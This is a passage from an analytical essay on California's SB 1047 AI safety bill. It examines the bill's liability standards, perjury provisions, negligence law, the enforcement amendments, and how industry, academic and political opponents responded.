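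Brookings agreed that such confidence was unattainable, but pointed out that the bill did not require it. When the Caltech researchers released their letter, the standard was reasonable assurance, which under the bill's definition "does not mean full certainty or practical certainty". The claim about guarantees also misdescribed the exemption, which was optional.

From 20 June, the protocol had to give reasonable assurance that the developer would not produce a model posing an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm. The developer did not have to be certain of this, and the model could still pose some risk. A company that was fairly confident its model added only a tiny risk of a successful attack could have met the standard without proving that no attack would happen.

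The critics had a better case before the bill was amended on 5 June. Until then, a developer seeking the exemption had to "reasonably exclude the possibility" that its model "may come close" to a hazardous capability. Excluding a possibility sounds much like proving a negative, and the bill did not yet include the sentence about certainty. Even so, the word "reasonably" meant the standard required less than proof.

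Even under the later definition, developers could fairly have complained that they did not know how much confidence the state wanted, because the definition ruled out only the highest levels. Financial auditors use "reasonable assurance" for a high but not absolute level of confidence, which suggests that a developer needed more than a belief that its model was probably safe. That usage does not settle whether 95 per cent confidence would have been enough for a model that might help start a pandemic. The Senate Judiciary Committee had warned in April that reasonableness appeared in so many of the bill's definitions and standards that people might struggle to interpret it.

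Brookings thought that the false claims about proof had probably contributed to Wiener's decision in August to replace the standard with reasonable care.

### Whether developers could go to jail for mistakes

Y Combinator made the best-known version of the perjury claim in a letter opposing the bill. The letter, which about 140 AI startups also signed, warned that developers "could go to jail simply for failing to anticipate misuse of their software", as quoted in Silicon Republic's *Y Combinator rallies start-ups against California's AI safety bill*.

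Under the California perjury standard that Brookings quotes, a defendant must wilfully state that information is true while knowing that it is false, so failing to anticipate something is not enough. In his July reply to Y Combinator and Andreessen Horowitz, Wiener wrote that "Good faith mistakes are not perjury" and that harms from a model and wrong predictions about its performance were not perjury either.

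Suppose a chief technology officer trusts the company's tests and certifies that a model lacks hazardous capabilities, and a terrorist later uses the model to make a weapon. The officer made a mistake but did not commit perjury. The certificate would have been a lie if the officer had signed it after reading an internal report showing that the model could help make the weapon. Y Combinator's claim describes the honest mistake, which the law would not have punished.

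An officer who signed without knowing whether the certificate was true would have been at greater legal risk. California's Penal Code treats an unqualified statement of something the speaker does not know to be true as equivalent to a knowing falsehood. Honest belief is still a defence, but an officer who had never looked at the test results might have struggled to show it. The safest course would have been to certify what the company had done and found, without asserting flatly that the model was harmless.

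In the text of 8 April, the penalty of perjury applied only to the certificate that a developer submitted before training. The Senate Judiciary Committee had suggested making the certification process consistent, and on 16 April the drafters extended the penalty to the certificate submitted after training and the annual one. Once the exemption was gone, developers would have certified their compliance with the bill instead of their models' harmlessness. The June amendments also required the officer who signed the annual certificate to describe what they had reviewed and how they had verified compliance. An officer who did this would have had little reason to fear prosecution for an honest mistake.

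*California's Proposed AI Safety Law Puts Developers at Risk* argued more carefully that a developer could not be sure it had complied, because researchers disagreed about what counted as "appropriate" protection for a model. With perjury as a possible penalty, it argued, some developers would hire expensive lawyers and others would hold back new products. But vague duties would have made perjury harder to prove, because a prosecutor would have had to show that the officer knew the company had broken an unclear rule. Even so, a company might well have feared a prosecution that would probably fail, and paid for advice to avoid it.

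Developers who lied could have gone to prison. From the New World's *Block SB 1047* quotes a Senate Appropriations Committee estimate that the expansion of felony perjury could add "hundreds of thousands of dollars" in county incarceration costs. The estimate confirms that the bill expanded a serious crime, but not that honest developers would have committed it. Brookings adds that prosecutors rarely charge perjury and even more rarely win convictions, because intent is hard to prove. It also reports a concern that an ambitious prosecutor might have abused the provision.

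The August amendments removed the criminal penalty for perjury. Campus Technology's *California AI Regulation Bill Advances to Assembly Vote with Key Amendments* (2024) reported that only civil penalties remained for false statements to the authorities. Brookings doubted that this would make much practical difference because perjury convictions are rare. The change mattered most for an executive who knowingly concealed a dangerous test result, since the threat of prison might have deterred someone whose company could easily afford a fine.

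## Reasonable care and enforcement before harm

In August 2024, Wiener replaced the "reasonable assurance" standard with the ordinary negligence standard in section 1714 of the California Civil Code, which makes people responsible for injuries they cause through carelessness. The change left two disputes unresolved. Critics doubted that anyone could say what care was reasonable for such a new technology, and Anthropic objected to letting the state penalise a careless developer before its model had hurt anyone.

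### How a court decides whether care was reasonable

A person who sues for negligence must prove that the defendant owed a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused an injury, according to the notes in *CACI No. 400. Negligence*, Justia's copy of a standard California jury instruction. The judge decides whether the duty exists and states the standard of care. If reasonable people could disagree about whether the defendant met the standard, the jury decides.

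Under a companion instruction, reproduced in Nakase Wade's *401. Basic Standard of Care* (2003), jurors consider what a reasonably careful person would have done in the same situation. Failing to act can be negligent, and the care required increases with the danger.

Suppose a developer tests a model for two weeks, finds nothing alarming and releases it, and someone then uses it to make a nerve agent. The developer would not be negligent merely because its tests missed the danger. The jury would have to decide whether a careful developer, knowing what this one knew, would have tested longer or differently.

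Lawyers and economists often assess whether someone took reasonable care with a formula from a 1947 case, although jurors are not given one. The case concerned a barge that broke loose in New York Harbor and sank while its crewman was away. Judge Learned Hand wrote that the owner's duty depended on the probability of an accident (P), the size of the loss (L) and the burden of preventing the accident (B). Under this formula, omitting a precaution is negligent when B is less than P × L.

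Suppose a $1 million test would reveal a flaw in a model and let the developer prevent a cyberattack that would do $500 million of damage. If the chance of the attack is 1 in 100, the expected loss is $5 million, so a careful developer would run the test. If the chance is 1 in 10,000, the expected loss is $50,000, and a careful developer could reasonably skip it. The expected loss equals the cost of the test when the chance is 1 in 500.

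The calculation assumes that the test always catches the flaw. If the test caught it only half the time, it would be worth half as much, and the developer should run it only if the chance of an attack were above 1 in 250.

The main difficulty is estimating the probability. Harbour companies had long experience of barges breaking loose, but nobody had seen a frontier model cause a catastrophe. Two competent experts could put the chance of the attack at 1 in 100 and 1 in 10,000, on opposite sides of the break-even point. If a jury gave both estimates equal weight, the average would be about 1 in 200, the expected loss would be about $2.5 million, and skipping the test would be negligent. If it gave the higher estimate a weight of only 10 per cent, the expected loss would be about $545,000, and skipping the test would be reasonable. Skipping the test becomes negligent when the weight on the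 higher estimate reaches about 19 per cent, and a jury would have no accident records from which to judge whether that weight is too high.

The problem is worse for larger harms. If a pandemic would cost $1 trillion, the same $1 million test is worth running whenever the probability of that pandemic is above one in a million. Nobody can tell whether the probability for an untested model is one in a million or one in a hundred million. Developers also learn the probability by testing, so the first tests of a new model are worth more than the formula suggests.

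A jury that knows about the disaster may also overestimate how likely it seemed beforehand. In *Gilead Tenofovir Cases* (2026), a California Supreme Court decision about a drug company, Justice Groban repeated a lower court's warning that "with hindsight, everything is foreseeable". Courts therefore judge whether a harm was foreseeable from the information available when the defendant acted.

### Care, risk and assurance

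SB 1047 used "reasonable care" for the developer's conduct and "unreasonable risk" for the danger that remained. The earlier term, "reasonable assurance", had concerned how confident the developer could be that the danger was acceptable. Fathom, an AI policy group, explains how ordinary law connects care and risk: negligence means creating or failing to avoid unreasonable risks of foreseeable harm, so a person can take risks without being negligent.

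Suppose a developer runs every test that leading experts recommend, and the results are ambiguous. It has taken reasonable care in testing, but it may not have reasonable assurance that the model is safe. Whether it may release the model depends on whether the remaining risk is unreasonable. A developer that tests nothing and happens to build a harmless model has failed to take reasonable care, even though its model poses no unreasonable risk.

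Brookings thought that "reasonable assurance" had probably required more of developers than "reasonable care", which had centuries of precedent behind it. It expected the change to reasonable care to produce less rigorous safety work but more legal certainty.

The final text, as AGORA reproduces it, applied a reasonable-care standard to several duties, including designing tests and choosing safeguards. But its ban on dangerous releases depended only on whether the risk was unreasonable. If a careful developer's tests missed a serious danger, a literal reading would have made the release unlawful. A court might have avoided this result by judging the risk from what the developer could have known, as negligence law does.

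To decide whether a developer had taken reasonable care, a court had to consider four factors, which the bill called "relevant but not conclusive":

- the quality of the developer's safety and security protocol;
- how faithfully the developer implemented and followed it;
- whether the protocol, in quality and implementation, was inferior, comparable or superior to those of developers with comparably powerful models;
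- the quality and rigour of the developer's work to investigate, document, evaluate and manage the risks of critical harm.

The factors partly make up for one another's weaknesses. A company could follow its protocol faithfully by promising very little in it, but it would then do badly on the protocol's quality. A company that avoided learning about its model's dangers would do badly on investigation. The list omitted the cost of precautions and the benefits of releasing a model, but it was not exclusive, so a court could still have considered both.

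The comparison with other developers would have given companies the most practical guidance, since the bill required each developer to publish its protocol. But a redacted protocol describes only what a rival plans to do, so a company could not easily have known whether its implementation was comparable. There would also have been very few rivals for comparison. If three companies had trained models of similar power and two had weak protocols, the third could have looked careful by copying them.

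The words "not conclusive" would have protected the public in that case. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025), a paper on managing the risks of frontier AI, cites a 1932 precedent in which a court found that a tugboat's owner had breached the duty of care because the boat had no working radio receiver, although tugboats commonly went without one. A court could likewise have decided that the whole AI industry was careless.

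### Whether developers already had this duty

In *A Heated California Debate Offers Lessons for AI Safety Governance*, Kohler and Klaus (2024) report the critics' complaint that the bill's audits would base liability on best practices that did not exist. Kohler and Klaus side instead with Brookings, which argued that negligence law already required reasonable care from AI developers and that the bill mostly clarified what this meant.

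The general part of the supporters' claim is sound. As the legal website Lawfare explains, a company owes a duty of care to everyone its activities foreseeably put at risk, not only to its customers. Even Hyperdimensional, a newsletter that had accused California of strangling AI, accepts in *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* that tort liability, which includes negligence, applies to software unless a law excludes it. *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, a 2026 Yale Journal on Regulation article by the legal scholar Ramakrishnan, concludes that ordinary negligence is the only kind of tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers.

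But SB 1047 was largely about strangers misusing a model, and the law on that is much less settled. Ramakrishnan thinks developers should sometimes be liable for misuse, but finds it unclear how far that liability should extend. One of his examples is a model that teaches programming so well that a novice learns to break into databases. Holding the developer liable simply because its model taught well would discourage useful products. Courts have limited similar claims, for example by ruling that car dealers have no duty to check whether their customers hold valid driving licences.

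A developer might also argue that the user, not the company, caused the harm. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) describes a possible defence that a user who jailbreaks a model (tricks it into ignoring its safeguards) breaks the chain of causation. This defence would be weak if the developer had carelessly failed to protect the model against jailbreaks, since that protection should have prevented exactly what the user did. It would be stronger if the user had defeated good safeguards by a method nobody had anticipated.

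Even if a court recognised a duty of care, it would still have to divide fault among several parties. *Acting with AI* (2026) accepts that AI failures may be foreseeable in general, which helps to establish that a developer owes some duty, but argues that this does not settle each party's share of the fault. An attack might involve the terrorist, a company that had removed an open-weight model's refusals and the developer that had published the weights.

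The *Gilead* decision of August 2026 shows how a California court might limit the duty. Patients who had suffered side effects from an HIV drug accepted that it was not defective, but argued that Gilead had been negligent in delaying a safer one. Justice Groban wrote that section 1714 creates a default duty of care, which courts can limit for whole categories of cases. The California Supreme Court set out this approach in *Rowland v. Christian*, a 1968 case about a guest injured by a cracked tap. Courts consider how foreseeable the harm was, how closely it was connected to the defendant's conduct, moral blame, the burden a duty would impose and the availability of insurance.

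The court ruled for Gilead, reasoning that early trials could not show the new drug was safer, and that any benefit to patients depended on later decisions by regulators and doctors. It also worried that juries would second-guess research decisions made under scientific uncertainty. A frontier developer could make similar arguments, because its test results are also uncertain and an attacker independently chooses to misuse its model.

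The comparison is limited because the patients blamed Gilead for being slow to develop a second drug, not for selling a dangerous one. An AI developer that releases a model capable of helping with a biological weapon has itself created a risk. The court also said that a defendant is more blameworthy if it knows of a hidden danger and fails to take reasonable measures against it. This would apply to a developer that saw the danger in its own tests and failed to take such measures.

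A more serious problem for victims is that the court doubted a manufacturer can be negligent when its product has no defect. Ramakrishnan defends negligence liability partly because it can hold a company liable for carelessly giving a dangerous but working model to the wrong people. If California courts classified AI models as products, the *Gilead* reasoning would cast doubt on that advantage. He notes that no state court has clearly resolved whether software is a product or a service.

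Existing negligence law also generally doesn't let victims recover purely financial losses. In the earlier example of an AI agent that defrauds 20,000 people of $600 million, the victims might recover nothing from a negligent developer. SB 1047 probably counted this fraud as a critical harm, so it went beyond the existing duty.

The supporters were therefore right about the standard but too confident about how far the duty extended. SB 1047 would have required developers to take reasonable care against misuse by strangers before courts had decided whether such a duty existed. Section 1714 already has a comparable provision for firearms, which states that their design, distribution and marketing are not exempt from the duty of ordinary care.

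*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) proposes protecting developers that join a private oversight scheme from tort liability for their users' misuse. A weaker version would presume that these developers had taken reasonable care unless the victim proved otherwise. The proposal makes sense only if developers already face some risk of such liability.

The critics' complaint that "reasonable care" is vague also applies to ordinary negligence law. If nobody knows what the term means for a frontier model, companies still face that uncertainty after the veto, without the bill's four factors to help them.

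The bill would have made that uncertainty matter sooner. In an ordinary negligence case, a company has to defend its precautions only after someone is injured. SB 1047 required precautions whether or not anyone was hurt, so the state could have accused a company of carelessness at any time. The vagueness objection was therefore most persuasive against enforcement before harm.

### Anthropic's proposal to wait for a catastrophe

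The July version of the bill allowed the state to seek large penalties from a developer with an inadequate protocol, even if its model had harmed nobody. Anthropic called this pre-harm enforcement and considered it suitable for a mature industry with known best practices, but not for AI safety. It pointed out that its leaders had spent months drafting its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary plan similar to the protocol in the bill, and had still found many ambiguities when they first applied it to a product. It argued that a state agency with no experience of building frontier models might require the wrong precautions and make the whole industry follow them.

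Anthropic proposed requiring developers to publish a protocol but letting them decide what was in it. Before any harm, the state could act only if a developer failed to write, publish or implement its protocol, made materially false statements about it, or created an imminent risk of catastrophe. After a catastrophe, a developer would share liability if its protocol had been weaker than best practices or relevant standards required and that weakness had played a material part in the harm. It could be liable even if someone else had misused the model.

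Anthropic's proposal let companies experiment and gave them a financial reason to do it well. It was also fair to sceptics, since a company that considered catastrophe impossible could spend little on preventing it and accept the consequences if it was wrong. But the proposal still depended on best practices that did not yet exist. Anthropic expected them to emerge as companies revised their protocols, and a court would have had to identify them after a disaster, when hindsight bias is strongest.

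Deterrence also works poorly when the possible harm would cost more than the company is worth. Suppose a $20 million precaution would remove a 1 in 10,000 chance of a $1 trillion pandemic. The expected loss to society is $100 million, so the precaution is worth taking. But a company worth $50 billion cannot lose more than $50 billion, so its expected loss is at most $5 million. A company that considered only its finances would skip the precaution.

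Ramakrishnan adds that the threat of lawsuits discourages developers from investigating and disclosing risks. A test that reveals a danger can later become evidence that the company knew about it. He calls liability after harm inadequate on its own, and in some respects perverse, because society relies on these companies to discover the risks. He concludes that the government or neutral experts need power to check developers' work in advance. Anthropic's plan would have made companies publish their protocols, but a company could have written one that required very little testing.

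### What the state could still do before harm

The August amendments adopted much of Anthropic's proposal. Wiener dropped the planned Frontier Model Division, limited the main penalty to violations that caused harm or an imminent threat, and made the quality of a developer's protocol one of the four factors. On 21 August, Anthropic (2024) wrote to Governor Newsom that the bill was now about halfway between the original and the version Anthropic had proposed. The company thought the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, but still had concerns about enforcement.

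Under the final text, the Attorney General could seek the main penalty only once a critical harm had occurred or was imminent, but other forms of relief had no such limit. Brookings overstated the change when it wrote that the Attorney General could now sue only in those circumstances.

| Relief available to the Attorney General | Did the text require harm or an imminent threat? |
|---|---|
| Main penalty on developers, up to 10 or 30 per cent of the cost of training compute | Yes |
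| Injunction, or a court declaration that a developer had broken the law | No |
| Damages, including punitive damages | No, although damages normally compensate for a loss |
| Penalties on cluster operators and auditors, up to $10 million for related violations | No |
| Labor Code penalties for violating whistleblower protections | No |
| Legal costs and any other relief the court considered appropriate | No |

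The main penalty also did not require a critical harm. A violation was enough if it injured one person or caused "theft or misappropriation of property", which could arguably have included the theft of a developer's own model weights. If a company neglected its security and thieves copied its model, the state might have sought a penalty before anyone used the copy. Anthropic had wanted an exception for imminent catastrophic risks, but the final text referred more broadly to an imminent risk or threat to public safety.

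One concern Anthropic raised in August was that the Attorney General could still use injunctions to enforce the whole bill before any harm occurred. Anthropic considered this power much narrower than the earlier ones but still open to overreach. A court could have ordered a company to publish its protocol, hire an auditor or run missing tests. It could also have blocked a release if the state proved an unreasonable risk. Blocking a release could cost a company far more than a fine if a rival released a similar model in the meantime.

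The bill did little to deter lesser violations. A company that skipped a $5 million testing programme and harmed nobody would have faced little more than an order to run the tests and perhaps to pay the state's legal costs. If it thought the state was unlikely to notice, it would have had a financial reason to put off the tests. Brookings concluded that the amendment had significantly reduced the bill's protective power, and it was right about penalties, though wrong about injunctions.

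The annual audits made the state more likely to notice violations, but they also brought back some of the uncertainty that Anthropic had hoped to remove. Auditors had to assess compliance with all of a developer's main duties, including the duty to take reasonable care. An auditor can check whether a company ran the tests it promised, but a jury would normally decide whether those tests amounted to reasonable care, after hearing evidence from both sides.

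Anthropic pointed out that developers did not have to accept an auditor's recommendations. But the auditor had to record any violations, and the developer had to publish a redacted report and send a copy to the Attorney General. A finding of inadequate care could have supported a request for an injunction, and after a disaster it would have been powerful evidence in court. The auditor's opinion could have become the standard for reasonable care in practice long before a judge considered what the law required.

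The Government Operations Agency could have increased or reduced this effect. Its guidance on preventing unreasonable risks was not binding, but its rules for auditors were. If the agency had required auditors to check for particular tests, companies would have had a strong reason to run them even though no law required it. Anthropic's best understanding was that the arrangement would not lead to unnecessary enforcement before harm, but it found the wording ambiguous enough to cause concern. The agency had until 1 January 2027 to issue both the guidance and the rules, a year after the duty to hire auditors began.

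## Whether clearer definitions reduced the opposition

If confusing definitions caused the opposition to SB 1047, clearer ones should have won over some opponents. The August amendments provide a rough test because they addressed several common complaints about the text. Wiener removed the penalty of perjury, limited the shutdown duty to models the developer controlled, and replaced "reasonable assurance" with a standard that courts already knew. Anthropic, which had withheld its support, then cautiously approved of the bill. Most other opponents who responded stayed opposed, but they wrote less about the wording and more about whether California should regulate AI models at all.

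### Drafting complaints, misreadings and objections of principle

Some objections were about drafting, which the Legislature could answer by amending the text. Others were based on misreadings of the text. The rest were objections in principle, either to regulating AI models instead of their uses or to a state regulating AI.

In its letter of 26 March, the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF, 2024), a civil liberties group that sells no AI models, complained that the bill used the phrases "sustained sequence" and "unsafe behavior" without defining them. This was a complaint about drafting, and both phrases were gone by June. EFF also objected to criminal penalties for developers whose safety determinations turned out to be wrong, but the penalties were for perjury, which does not include honest mistakes.

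The objection of principle came from the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They argued that a phishing email is just an email, and that the malicious part is usually the web page it links to, which the model is never given. A model could therefore refuse to write phishing emails only by refusing to write any emails. This argument works well for phishing but is weaker for a model that designs a pathogen, because the dangerous content is then in the model's own answer.

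EFF wanted the bill reduced to CalCompute, the public computing cluster, which would have meant deleting every safety duty, so clearer definitions could not have met its request. EFF called its position "support if amended", and the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection still listed it that way in June.

### What opponents wrote before August

The opposition began before most of the disputes over wording. According to Bloomberg Law's *AI Startups Push to Limit or Kill California Public Safety Bill*, groups representing the largest technology companies opposed the bill from its introduction in February. Startups and their investors became vocal only in late spring.

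Chamber of Progress (2024), one of those industry groups, objected on principle near the start of an 11 March letter that the bill regulated the developers of models instead of "problematic users, or even problematic applications". It then called the safety certification unworkable and argued that the bill's treatment of derivative models favoured incumbents over startups. In June the Assembly committee still quoted the passage on incumbents word for word, although the Legislature had by then changed the definition of a derivative model.

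In June, the California Chamber of Commerce called the bill's requirements vague and impractical, and objected that the bill regulated AI technology "as opposed to its high-risk applications". It acknowledged that recent amendments had taken important steps toward addressing the open-source community's concerns, but it remained opposed.

Meta's complaint that month was mostly about testing. In a letter quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI*, the company objected to "a mandate to meet standards that don't exist" and to unrealistic duties for open-source developers. Clearer wording could have reduced Meta's uncertainty about what the state expected but could not have created the missing tests. Some parts of the bill attracted little criticism. The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024)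 notes that Meta, Microsoft and Google wrote little about the whistleblower protections in their lengthy letters to lawmakers.

Y Combinator's June letter is best known for the false claim that developers could go to jail for failing to anticipate misuse. Geek News Central's *Little Tech Brings a Big Flex to Sacramento* (2024) quotes a longer extract, in which Y Combinator first objected on principle that responsibility for misuse "should rest with those who abuse these tools", not with developers. Removing the perjury penalty addressed the claim about jail but not this objection.

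Andreessen Horowitz gave the most detailed criticism of the text in its letter of 2 August. Four of its seven main complaints, on the thresholds, perjury, vagueness and the kill switch, were largely about wording. The firm even objected that the definition of artificial intelligence used undefined words such as "outputs" and "environments", though their vagueness hardly mattered because the bill applied only above 10^26 operations and $100 million.

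The firm described its other legal objections as more fundamental. It argued that the bill would unconstitutionally burden interstate commerce and that developers could avoid it by leaving California. These arguments are in tension, because a law that companies can escape by moving puts less of a burden on business in other states. The firm also wrote that the technology industry had almost no regulation at the level of the developer, and that any AI regulation should target bad outcomes instead of restricting innovation. Lawmakers would have needed a different bill to meet these objections, though an amendment could have fixed the perjury clause.

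Before the August amendments, complaints about drafting and misreadings of the bill took up most of the space in the opponents' letters. Nearly all the letters also contained objections of principle, which came first in some of them.

### Positions after the amendments

The table gives each opponent's main objection, whether the final text met it, and a dated position.

| Opponent | Main objection | Did the final text meet it? | Position |
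|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Large penalties before any harm; a new agency with broad powers | About half of its requests | Benefits "likely outweigh" costs (21 August) |
| OpenAI | Frontier AI is a matter for the federal government | No | Opposed (21 August) |
| Google | The bill regulates development, not harmful uses | No | Opposed (September) |
| Meta | No agreed safety tests; unrealistic duties for open-source developers | Partly, through a more familiar standard of care and a narrower shutdown duty | Opposed (September) |
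| Andreessen Horowitz | Shifting thresholds, perjury, kill switch; burden on interstate commerce | Yes on perjury and most of the kill switch complaint; no on interstate commerce | Opposed (2 August) |
| Y Combinator | Jail for mistakes; users should be responsible for misuse | Yes on perjury; no on responsibility | Opposed (June) |
| California Chamber of Commerce | Vague duties; the bill regulates technology, not high-risk uses | Partly on vagueness; no on uses | Opposed (June) |
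| Chamber of Progress | The bill regulates developers, not users; impossible certification | Yes on certification before training; no on developers | A senior director asked for a veto (September) |
| Fei-Fei Li | The kill switch would destroy open-source AI | Yes | Opposed (August) |
| Zoe Lofgren and Anna Eshoo | Immature science; harm to open-source AI | Partly on open source; no on the science | Opposed (19 August) |
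| Six other House Democrats | Joined Lofgren and Eshoo in a letter to Newsom | As above | Asked for a veto (15 August) |
| Nancy Pelosi | The bill was "ill informed" | Not a complaint about particular wording | Opposed (August) |
| Electronic Frontier Foundation | Undefined terms; wanted only CalCompute | Some of the terms; no on CalCompute | Support if amended (June) |

The positions from June and early August predate the last amendments, so they cannot show whether those opponents later became less opposed. Letters may also overstate how many remained opposed, because a satisfied opponent has little reason to write again.

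Anthropic most clearly changed its position, but probably not because the definitions became clearer. In July, it had blamed the broad opposition on provisions that were not definitions and that it considered outside the bill's "safety core": penalties before harm, new state agencies, and rules on pricing, labour and cloud customers. It promised to support the bill if Wiener made every change it requested, but did not commit either way if he made only some.

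Wiener made about half of the changes Anthropic requested, including large cuts to the state's powers to act before harm occurred, but he kept the catch-all category of harm and did not exclude military and intelligence operations. He also kept the 72-hour deadline for reporting safety incidents, which Anthropic had wanted extended to 15 days. The company still came round to the bill, although two of its complaints about definitions had not been addressed. It seems to have cared more about what the state could do to a developer than about how precisely the bill defined a catastrophe.

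OpenAI (2024) announced its opposition to SB 1047 on 21 August, the same day that Anthropic wrote to Newsom. It argued that federal agencies had the expertise to handle national security risks and should be responsible for them, and that a patchwork of state laws would slow innovation. It thought states could still legislate on matters such as deepfakes and bias in hiring. Wiener replied that OpenAI "doesn't criticise a single provision of the bill", according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024). This was slightly unfair, because OpenAI did object to giving the Attorney General and a state board responsibility for weapons risks. But it did not complain that any term was unclear, and clearer definitions could not have resolved its objection to regulating these risks at the state level.

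Google and Meta also stayed opposed. *All Eyes on Sacramento* (Kohler, 2024), a Carnegie Endowment analysis, reported in September that they and OpenAI had mobilised against the bill because it regulated how companies developed models, not the harm from using them. *This controversial California AI bill was amended to quell Silicon Valley fears* (Los Angeles Times, 2024) reported that, shortly before the amendments, a Meta policy manager had called SB 1047 "actually a really hard bill to red line and fix". That could mean that the drafting was confusing or that Meta rejected the bill's basic design. Meta declined to discuss the amendments, so its response does not show which.

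The August amendments corrected the wording Fei-Fei Li had objected to, so her complaint should have been the easiest to resolve. Yet Russell Wald, deputy director of the Stanford institute that Li codirects, told the Los Angeles Times that the amendments were "more about optics than substance" and did little for academics and open-source developers. He said this within about a day of the changes, while Anthropic was still waiting for the new language, so he may not have read them closely. He may also have been thinking of the duty of care, which still made it legally risky to publish the weights of a dangerous model.

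Other advocates of open models had the same concern. Mozilla's *Statement on SB 1047* (2024) thanked Wiener for working with the organisation but said it remained deeply concerned that the bill would harm the open-source community and further concentrate the industry. The AI Alliance, an industry group that promotes open AI, said its concerns from May remained. On 12 September, NVCA, the venture capital association, asked Newsom to veto the bill. Todd O'Boyle, who had signed the Chamber of Progress's letter in March, also signed an *Open Letter* requesting a veto.

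The Senate's votes do not fit the theory either. Senators passed the bill 32 to 1 in May, when its definitions were most confusing, and 30 to 9 in August, after the Legislature had clarified and weakened it. Three months of campaigning separated the votes, so the amendments may still have prevented larger losses.

### The House members' letters of 15 and 19 August

Eight California Democrats in Congress, including Lofgren, Eshoo and Ro Khanna, asked Newsom on 15 August to veto the bill if it passed. The Assembly Appropriations Committee approved the amended version the same day. Lofgren and Eshoo wrote again on 19 August, this time to the speaker of the Assembly. Their second letter shows what difference the amendments made to two well-informed critics.

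Lofgren and Eshoo (2024) credited the amendments with "additional flexibility and clarity" and praised the new public reporting requirement. They also supported CalCompute and the whistleblower protections. But they found "substantial problems with the underlying construct of the bill" and wanted the Legislature to reject it.

Some of the earlier arguments had disappeared. On 7 August, Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology, had warned about the kill switch. She had also claimed that developers would have to follow guidance that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal standards body, had not yet produced.

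In *Setting the Record Straight*, a reply from the bill's cosponsor Encode Justice, Gandhi found the claim about NIST in the 15 August letter as well. He answered that the bill did not make NIST's guidance mandatory and that NIST had published detailed recommendations in July. The 19 August letter contains neither the warning about kill switches nor the claim that the guidance would be binding.

The more basic objections remained. Lofgren and Eshoo still thought that the science of AI safety was too immature to support such a restrictive law and that the bill would push developers toward closed models. They preferred to prevent attacks with weapons of mass destruction through federal controls on the physical tools needed to make the weapons. They pointed out that California could not stop someone in another state from publishing a dangerous model that Californians could then download. Any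 state law has this limit, although most companies then able to train a covered model were headquartered in California.

They also explained why they wanted the state to defer to Congress. Both had defended California's privacy laws against federal attempts to override them, so they did not oppose state regulation in general. They considered AI different because of its national and international reach. Gandhi replied that Congress had not acted and could override the bill whenever it did. His argument is strong as long as Congress does nothing, but it does not address the view that a bad state law would be worse than none.

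Lofgren and Eshoo's complaint about the bill's narrow scope shows how difficult it was to satisfy everyone. Earlier critics had claimed that the bill would crush startups, and its authors had answered that only a few large companies would have to comply. Lofgren and Eshoo worried that those companies could influence the rules to protect their own power. Andreessen Horowitz had similarly objected to the bill's advisory committee on open-source AI. Wiener presented the committee as support for open developers, but the firm predicted that its guidelines could only add to those developers' burdens.

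### How much the complexity mattered

The bill's complexity may have contributed to the opposition by giving critics more to object to and helping mistakes spread. The Legislature produced ten amended versions in about five months, so a critic could quote wording that had already changed. Readers also had to combine several definitions to work out who was responsible for what. According to *Lies and deception*, a commentary on the campaign against the bill, when Pelosi announced her opposition she cited Li and the House members, whose arguments included false claims. OpenAI then cited Pelosi and the House members. A mistake about the bill's text could therefore influence people who may never have checked it.

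Supporters also misdescribed the bill, which suggests that others, such as startup founders, could easily have misread it in good faith. Gandhi, a sponsor, wrote that responsibility passed to anyone who spent more than $10 million on fine-tuning, leaving out the separate compute threshold. Wiener, the bill's author, told investors in July that the Attorney General could sue only if a catastrophe had occurred, although the text at the time also allowed action against an imminent threat.

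The other explanation is that opponents objected to the bill out of commercial interest or principle, and complained about its wording because that was a respectable reason to give. Trade groups for the large companies objected from the start, and OpenAI opposed the final text without calling any of it unclear. Wiener complained in July that neither Y Combinator nor Andreessen Horowitz had sent him a detailed proposal for improving the bill.

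Their behaviour a year later supports this explanation. SB 53 dropped most of the disputed terms, yet OpenAI told Newsom that AI companies should have to comply only with federal standards. Andreessen Horowitz again suggested that some California bills might violate the Constitution's protection of interstate commerce. *Scott Wiener on his fight to make Big Tech disclose AI's dangers*, an interview from September 2025, describes both objections.

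This was not always a disguise. The Chamber of Progress stated its principle openly in March, and Lofgren and Eshoo explained theirs at length. People can sincerely believe that the law should punish criminals rather than the makers of general tools, and also have good reasons to dislike unclear drafting in a bill they would oppose anyway.

The timing suggests that the definitions widened the opposition but did not create it. Associations representing the largest companies opposed the bill immediately. The startups and investors who joined in late spring had more specific fears, about perjury, fine-tuning and losing access to open models. Unclear or badly explained text made those fears easier to believe, and clearer definitions in February might have kept some of these startups and investors neutral. In July, Wiener told Fortune (2024) that he had not appreciated "how toxic the division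 is". The corrections came in mid-August, two weeks before the final votes, and had little chance of persuading opponents.

In its August letter, Anthropic thought opposition had built up partly because the bill's supporters had not paid enough attention to avoiding unnecessary burdens until very late. It also thought much of the disagreement among experts came from a real dilemma: AI was advancing fast enough to need rules soon, but methods for controlling its risks were changing too quickly to write into law. Wiener could not have resolved that disagreement by drafting the bill better.

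### What supporters thought the amendments cost

The Assembly committee's June list of SB 1047's supporters includes the state council of the Service Employees International Union, the Latino Community Foundation, AI safety research groups and a number of small AI companies. The most prominent scientists who supported the bill were Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who had won the Turing Award for their work on deep learning. Bengio called the bill "a bare minimum for effective regulation", according to Kohler, and considered it light-touch because developers could design their own safety protocols. He also argued that publishing a model's weights could cause irreversible harm.

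Gandhi cited a poll in which 77 per cent of likely California voters supported the bill. This suggests that the public liked the idea of safety rules for powerful AI. It is weaker evidence of support for the bill itself, because most voters would have relied on the pollster's description of it.

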